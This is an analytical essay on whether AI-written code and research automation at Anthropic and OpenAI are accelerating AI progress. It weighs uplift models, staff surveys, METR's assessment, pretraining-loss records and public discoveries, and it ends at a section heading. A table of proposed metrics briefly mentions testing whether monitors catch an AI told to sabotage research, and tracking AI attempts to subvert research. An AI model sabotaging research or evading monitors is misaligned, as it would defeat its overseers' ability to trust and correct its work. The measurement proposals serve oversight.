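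Anthropic used a stricter definition, counting a session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged these sessions too. Staff choose which tasks to give Claude, so a rising rate could also mean that they have learned what it is good at. In that case, though, they would probably also be giving it harder problems as they came to trust it.

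OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's categories. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for asking other teams for help, and one team has stopped holding office hours. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Measuring the amount of output could understate AI's influence, because a decision to abandon a line of research takes one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI described people as setting the priorities and judging which results to pursue, which is consistent with the small share.

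### Why a large share can bring a small gain

None of these figures is uplift, which is how many times faster people or teams work with AI than they would without it. Amdahl's law gives the simplest way to see the difference. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that took 100 hours would now take 55, with 5 for coding and 50 for everything else. The researcher would work about 1.8 times as fast, even though AI might be writing every line of code. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 hours.

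| Fraction of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | If that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Staff at both companies have struggled to keep up with what AI produces. Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and found staff building tools to keep track of the agents instead. At OpenAI, each researcher who runs experiments was running more of them by August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

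A second difficulty is that AI changes what people choose to do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so Anthropic gained only what the fixes were worth, which may be much less than four years of an engineer's time. One commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for this reason that the fraction of work done by AI is close to useless as a survey question. In an earlier post there, the author guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

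### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks the code figures are evidence of more than this. Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone were probably helping researchers at Anthropic get more than twice as much done. He was estimating serial uplift, where an uplift of 2 is worth as much as having every researcher do everything at double speed. The argument is his own, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with it.

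Kwa starts from a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which research output depends on both code and everything else:

**research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)**

Here β is the fraction of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. If code output rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

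This is more than Amdahl's law seems to allow, since speeding up half the work can never more than double the total. The other calculation lets the mix of work change, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs code and other work in the same proportions as before. If that were true of AI research, and researchers wrote only the code they needed, code output couldn't have more than doubled either. It rose eightfold, so either researchers have found ways to use more code per idea, for example by testing more variations, or much of the extra code contributes little. Most of the dispute is over how much of the extra code is useful.

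Kwa then checked whether the answer depends on how well code can substitute for other work. Economists measure this with an elasticity, which is 0 when the two must be used together, like left and right shoes, and high when one can easily replace the other. Each row of the table uses a different elasticity and is consistent with eight times as much code.

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
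|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for the rest of a researcher's job, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free time for their other work. If it is a good substitute, they would have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour would produce the same amount. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps much less with high-stakes code than with routine code, and got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

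The calculated uplift depends little on the elasticity but much more on other assumptions. One is β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa kept at one half throughout although he was quite unsure of it. Under his basic formula, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of exactly 2 if β is one third, and less if β is lower.

Another is the quality of the code, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa used a middle value of 1.83 to reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, which lowered the uplift in his model with two kinds of code to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when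 AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters without the models becoming much wordier.

That reply doesn't address code that works but hardly matters. Kwa gave examples from METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Neither discount is extreme, but together they bring the estimate well below 2.

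The model also counts researchers' choice to spend time producing the code as evidence that the code is valuable. But people may write code with AI because it is enjoyable or easy, and they can misjudge whether it helps. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were new to the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, but the result is a reason not to treat people's choices as proof of value. Some of the extra code may also be for Anthropic's products, where it could earn the company money without advancing its research.

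The number could also be higher, because Kwa assumed that AI gives no help with reading, planning or analysis. If AI makes that work 1.3 times faster, his basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. An uplift of 2 is therefore plausible, but the volume of code can't establish it without better evidence of what the code is for.

### The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to such projects partly addresses the problem of new, low-value work. Anthropic called the overall claim plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought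 carefully about the question.

METR (2026) reviewed one such survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse questions, the way the company framed them and people's difficulty in estimating their own productivity.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted the fourfold figure because of what it would imply. His post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says he would radically shorten his timelines if the claim were true. AI progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers, so a fourfold gain for staff would speed it up by less than four times, but estimates of how much less differ. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take an uplift about ten times larger than it observed, which suggests about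 fortyfold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this, at least if Anthropic meant serial uplift. He guessed that about fivefold would be enough, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold. Kwa cites another formula of Greenblatt's, which multiplies labour to the power of 0.55 by computing power to the power of 0.45 and implies that 3.5-fold would be enough.

The next table shows the progress each view implies for a true fourfold uplift, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, as in that formula.

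| Source of the estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace of progress | Speed-up from a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, as Kwa cites it | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 5 | 1.8 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understood it | 8 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | About 40 | 1.3 |

People could therefore agree about the staff survey and still disagree about whether AI was adding 30% to the pace of progress or more than doubling it. In April, Anthropic said the acceleration was well short of a sustained doubling, which is a threshold in its safety rules. If the fortyfold figure is right, staff could become many times more productive before the company reached that threshold.

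Greenblatt's own forecast was much lower than a fourfold gain would imply. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. On his fivefold guess, that corresponds to an uplift of roughly 1.4 to 1.8. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before and attributed much of the change to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This estimate is evidence against the lowest figures for uplift, but it doesn't confirm the staff's figure.

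Tom's Hardware raised a more basic objection to *When AI builds itself*, pointing out that Anthropic did not say how much of the recent gain in capabilities came from AI improving AI, and how much from more computing power, more data and research led by people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the piece a "bait and switch" because it presented faster coding under human direction as if it were a system improving itself.

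### Measures that could narrow the dispute

Better measurements could settle parts of this argument. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes fourteen to track how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up safety research as much as other research, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| How to collect it | What to measure |
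|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on tests of research skill; how AI alone, people alone and mixed teams compare on such tests; whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; tendencies to misbehave; the fall in computing power needed to reach a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output, sorted by how closely people oversaw it; attempts by AI to subvert real research |
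| Company data | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power is divided among activities; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Records of how researchers spend their time would help most with Kwa's question. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting them with automatic time-tracking software, which would raise privacy concerns. If coding now takes 17% of researchers' time, code is a poor substitute for other work, whereas 83% would mean it is a good one. Records from before coding agents would also replace the guess that coding used to take half of researchers' time. If all the time that people save on code goes into reviewing what AI wrote, then review is the bottleneck.

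The cleanest way to measure uplift would be an experiment that randomly assigns who may use AI. Chan and colleagues rate this as only moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Such experiments have also become harder to run as the tools have improved. Kwa reports that METR couldn't run a new trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they find AI useful, but it also leaves researchers without a comparison group.

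Some of the data that companies could easily publish would be hard to interpret. Computing's share of research spending rises when AI replaces people, but also when a company buys more chips for bigger training runs. A fall in the number of researchers would be a clearer sign of automation, but a lab might well hire more researchers if they became more productive. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend reading several together. They also propose that companies report some of the more sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

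The ratings in Epoch's list are subjective, and Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows which of the tasks AI would have to take over to set off an explosion. Some tasks could disappear, since AI systems may not need memos to keep each other informed. New tasks could appear, and AI might eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. AI could then automate nearly all the listed tasks while people did work that isn't on the list, as the expanding-pie model predicts. To detect this, Epoch would have to keep adding tasks and publish scores for both the old and new lists.

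Waiting until research produces results faster would avoid most of these problems, but METR (2026) notes that this evidence comes late. METR also warns that accounts of AI's contributions to research favour the successes.

### Who chooses what to work on

Deciding what to research is the task that people still mostly do themselves. Claude is already far better than people at some work with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small training program. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, over 800 hours of combined work that cost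 about $18,000 in computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found moments in real research sessions when the researcher went off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It rated the best model's step as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

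Anthropic had selected 129 moments at which the researcher's choice left room for improvement, which made it easier for the models to do better. On another 127 moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one of these two sets, over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be poor for the newer model to win more than half the time. The improvement over time is evidence that the models' judgement is getting better, but it is still some way from being better than the researchers' overall.

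Anthropic argues that good judgement may matter less than people assume, because breakthrough ideas are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, a few people choosing directions could direct a very large number of agents. But Amdahl's law applies to these people as well, so the more agents each person directs, the more the lab's progress depends on how quickly that person can tell good results from bad.

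A high share of AI-written code, long agent hours and heavy spending on computing are all likely on either path, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. A confirmed uplift of 2 or 3 would be somewhat more informative, because people who expect AI to get stuck on the hard parts of research would find it surprising. It still wouldn't show that each gain leads to a larger one.

The signs that would favour an explosion are changes in the work people still do themselves, such as AI choosing better research directions than people would have, companies letting it start large training runs without approval, and people no longer finding useful work to add. A long plateau in which AI leads most tasks, but people still set the goals and spend more and more of their time on review, would fit gradual diffusion better. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude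 leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 forecast extends an existing trend, but the forecast of near-full automation requires the level 5 reading, which was zero in August, to rise.

That zero is weaker evidence against an explosion than it may seem. Epoch AI points out that, depending on the definition, an explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be making researchers substantially more productive. Progress could accelerate for some time while people still chose every project.

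## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Handing research to AI leads to an intelligence explosion only if better models then arrive faster. Several measurements published in 2026 show capabilities rising faster than before. It is harder to show that AI caused the change, because the labs were also adopting new training methods and running many more chips.

### Finding a bend in a trend

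A single benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, so researchers who study long trends combine many benchmarks into a capability index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how its researchers built a mathematics index on a comparable scale. From the record of which models answered which questions, they estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question:

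**probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two extra units raise it to 88%.

The size of an index point is arbitrary, so "twice as fast" on one scale doesn't mean the same as "twice as fast" on another. Stretching one end of a scale more than the other can create or remove a bend in the trend, while stretching the whole scale evenly changes every slope by the same factor. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals, the gains in hours keep growing while the doubling time stays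 the same. Epoch AI therefore analysed the logarithm of the horizon, which rises in a straight line when doubling is steady.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the dates chosen. In Epoch AI's published scores, the record rose by about 4 points a year between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by about 17 points a year until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, an apparent fourfold acceleration. If the earlier period starts instead with DeepMind's Gopher, three months before GPT-3.5, the acceleration falls to about 1.7-fold.

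Fitting a line through all the record-setting models reduces this problem, but a more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI therefore compared how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the test.

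### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which labs train with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check.

In the study published in April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures had accelerated: the general index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

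The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the rate of progress. The three measures that did accelerate draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

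AI research automation can hardly explain the acceleration in 2024. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model that September, and Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. A new training method had nearly doubled the pace without much help from AI, which weakens a later doubling as evidence for a feedback loop.

The gain from a new method should also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated benchmark, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the labs' computing and could no longer grow faster than the rest. If growth kept accelerating after that, there would have to be another explanation.

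### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a later acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

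METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so comparing them could understate real progress.

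Part of the increase, though probably not all of it, may also be a jump rather than a steeper trend. Mythos, a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier Opus line, scored unusually well. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well.

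| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Before the newest unreleased models were added | About 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 after the jump |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

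Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. This makes it hard to measure differences between the newest models, which are the ones that matter most for the estimate.

### How METR attributed the change to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, an 80% share would mean that AI is adding about 72% of the old pace and everything else about 18%.

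METR based part of its argument on ruling out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was mostly responsible for keeping the pace high a year later. That order is plausible because models released in late 2025 were developed over the preceding months, when Anthropic's staff had only begun to produce much more code with AI. Most of the eightfold rise in their code came in 2026.

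The rest of the argument isn't public, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause, AI must have contributed mainly by making human researchers faster.

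Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, roughly estimated the research speedup needed to double the overall rate of AI progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Training compute and better algorithms multiply each other's effect on capabilities, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. But better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes a ninefold uplift to researchers' work.

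Cotra estimated the required uplift at 4 to 9, allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it. Her rough figure for the present is 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which fits her figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

The same reasoning can be used to check METR's 80% figure. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for AI to add 0.72 to the overall pace. That takes an uplift of about 6. Thomas Kwa's central estimate, based on how much code Anthropic was producing in the spring, was 2.5. An uplift of that size would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which accounts for roughly a third of the acceleration METR measured. Kwa's main calculation assumed that AI helped only with coding,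 and the models have improved since, so both estimates could be right. But for METR's attribution to hold, AI must be helping much more than the code figures alone show.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't involve research automation. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar at the time. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company then caught up and took the lead. Each company had sped up once, by about the same factor, so the industry wasn't moving four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic's change could therefore be the same gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

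This would also help explain why METR's figure dropped to 1.4 when it included other developers, since a company catching up improves faster than the industry's best score. AI may still have contributed. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration, as METR's view of late 2025 allows, with AI assistance later sustaining it. If a new method caused the change, Anthropic's scores should now follow a steeper but straight line and eventually slow down. If each model makes the next one arrive sooner, the line should keep getting steeper, and other developers should see a further acceleration once their staff rely on AI as heavily as Anthropic's do. One year of data from one company isn't yet enough to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

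Another objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but labs also use computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI had made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. On that assumption, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

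Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, slightly larger than the one for computing. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce METR's 80% to about 44%. Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, so the correction depends on whether Anthropic increased its computing that much.

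AI's contribution also depends on whether indirect effects count. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made researchers more productive, AI would still be an indirect cause of the whole gain. But Eth and Davidson's software explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips, so the smaller share, which leaves out the gain from extra chips, is the relevant one for predicting it.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

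The other major measurement comes from OpenAI and covers pretraining, an earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that progress in AI depends heavily on how well models do this. He published the record of OpenAI's base models, which haven't yet gone through later training such as reinforcement learning. He hoped developers could use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards.

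The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

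OpenAI tested models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. On Raschka's definition, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

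*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to OpenAI's scores, leaving out an unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the earlier line was nearly flat. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.09 over four years, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI made most of its progress through reasoning and other later training. The index was accelerating during those years. Part of the bend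 in 2026 may therefore reflect renewed work on pretraining after a period of neglect.

Measurement problems could also exaggerate the change. In 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a tokenizer that splits text differently, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the scores don't correct for this. The switch would distort the earlier line more than the recent fall. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. Predicting one company's code may also be a poor guide to other abilities.

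Reasoning training can't directly explain the fall in OpenAI's base-model loss in 2026, even if it explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. A base model's loss doesn't include the gains from reinforcement learning, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that reasoning at length doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. So OpenAI was finding better ways to pretrain, using much more computing, or both.

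We can't tell from the record whether AI is the cause. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If he is right about the timing, AI's largest contribution to pretraining is still ahead, and people may have made much of the improvement so far.

### Algorithms or computing power?

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's scores plotted against training compute. If each model used ten times as much compute as the last, a rapid fall in loss would mostly come from OpenAI having more chips. If compute barely grew, the fall would have come from better algorithms and data, which a software feedback loop would improve.

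In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. This supports METR's view that faster growth in training compute didn't drive the acceleration.

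It also makes a large role for AI more plausible. If algorithms normally supply 80% of progress instead of half, the uplift required for METR's 80% attribution falls from about 6 to 3.6. That is close to the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported in March, though the survey may be weak evidence. But rapid algorithmic progress isn't new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) had already estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, over a period mostly before AI did much research. Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with Tadepalli's objection.

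Large efficiency gains have appeared outside the leading labs too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic, which has far fewer chips than the leading labs, attributes this to algorithmic improvements that compounded over time. If its result holds up on larger models, pretraining can still be made much more efficient. A software explosion would require such room for improvement, but the result doesn't show that AI is finding the improvements.

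### Discoveries made in public

Outsiders can't easily check the labs' records, so it helps to see whether publicly recorded discoveries are also coming faster. For METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used AI agents to collect and analyse public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, whether or not anyone credited AI with the discoveries. They warned that mistakes probably remained.

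Security showed the sharpest change. The table compares published vulnerabilities, with yearly rates that assume the rest of 2026 resembles the part already counted.

| Software | 2025 | 2026, up to | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Marked as involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36, 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39, 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
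| Firefox | 210 | 342, 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

METR found that most of the additional discoveries in cURL and OpenSSL were marked as involving AI. Discoveries with such marks account for little of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft, where researchers may be using AI without saying so or may be searching harder. Discoveries of more serious flaws generally accelerated less. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the total number of known vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so the gap may narrow.

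Mathematics was harder to judge in August. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. Lists of open problems give a firmer baseline, although few lists have enough solved problems to show a trend. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In 2026, two more had been fully solved by August, and another had been half solved. AI was responsible for one of the full solutions and for the half solution. AI also produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of open problems. But progress on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry had slowed, and nobody had credited AI with solving any of them. METR concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat.

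A sharp acceleration in mathematics became much clearer in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

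OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. In November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described these results in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

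A result from a short prompt may still depend on human expertise in training the model, choosing the problem and checking the answer, as METR warned in August. But the autumn's results are strong evidence that AI can speed up a field of research very quickly once it becomes good enough.

Algorithms matter most for an intelligence explosion because labs improve AI by finding more efficient ones. METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress in any of seven data series, five of which appear below.

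| Series | Progress | AI's visible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun: time to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware | About 700 times faster from 2019 to 2026 | Five contributions, a fairly small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun: time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | Latest accepted record about 23% below the previous 2.59 seconds | Set the latest record |
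| Gurobi, software for planning and scheduling problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022–2025 | None credited |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One change, which made it 0.6% faster |
| Exponent for multiplying large matrices | From 2.3737 to 2.371339 since 2010 | None |

The nanoGPT speedrun is the closest public equivalent to the labs' own work. Participants made little progress from January to August 2025 but have improved the record regularly since September. The recent improvement could reflect unacknowledged help from AI, but METR found it difficult to say whether progress had accelerated overall. The other two series are a competition to compress Wikipedia, where the record hasn't changed since October 2023, and a public library of planning problems, which was busiest around the start of 2020.

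### Why algorithms might lag behind

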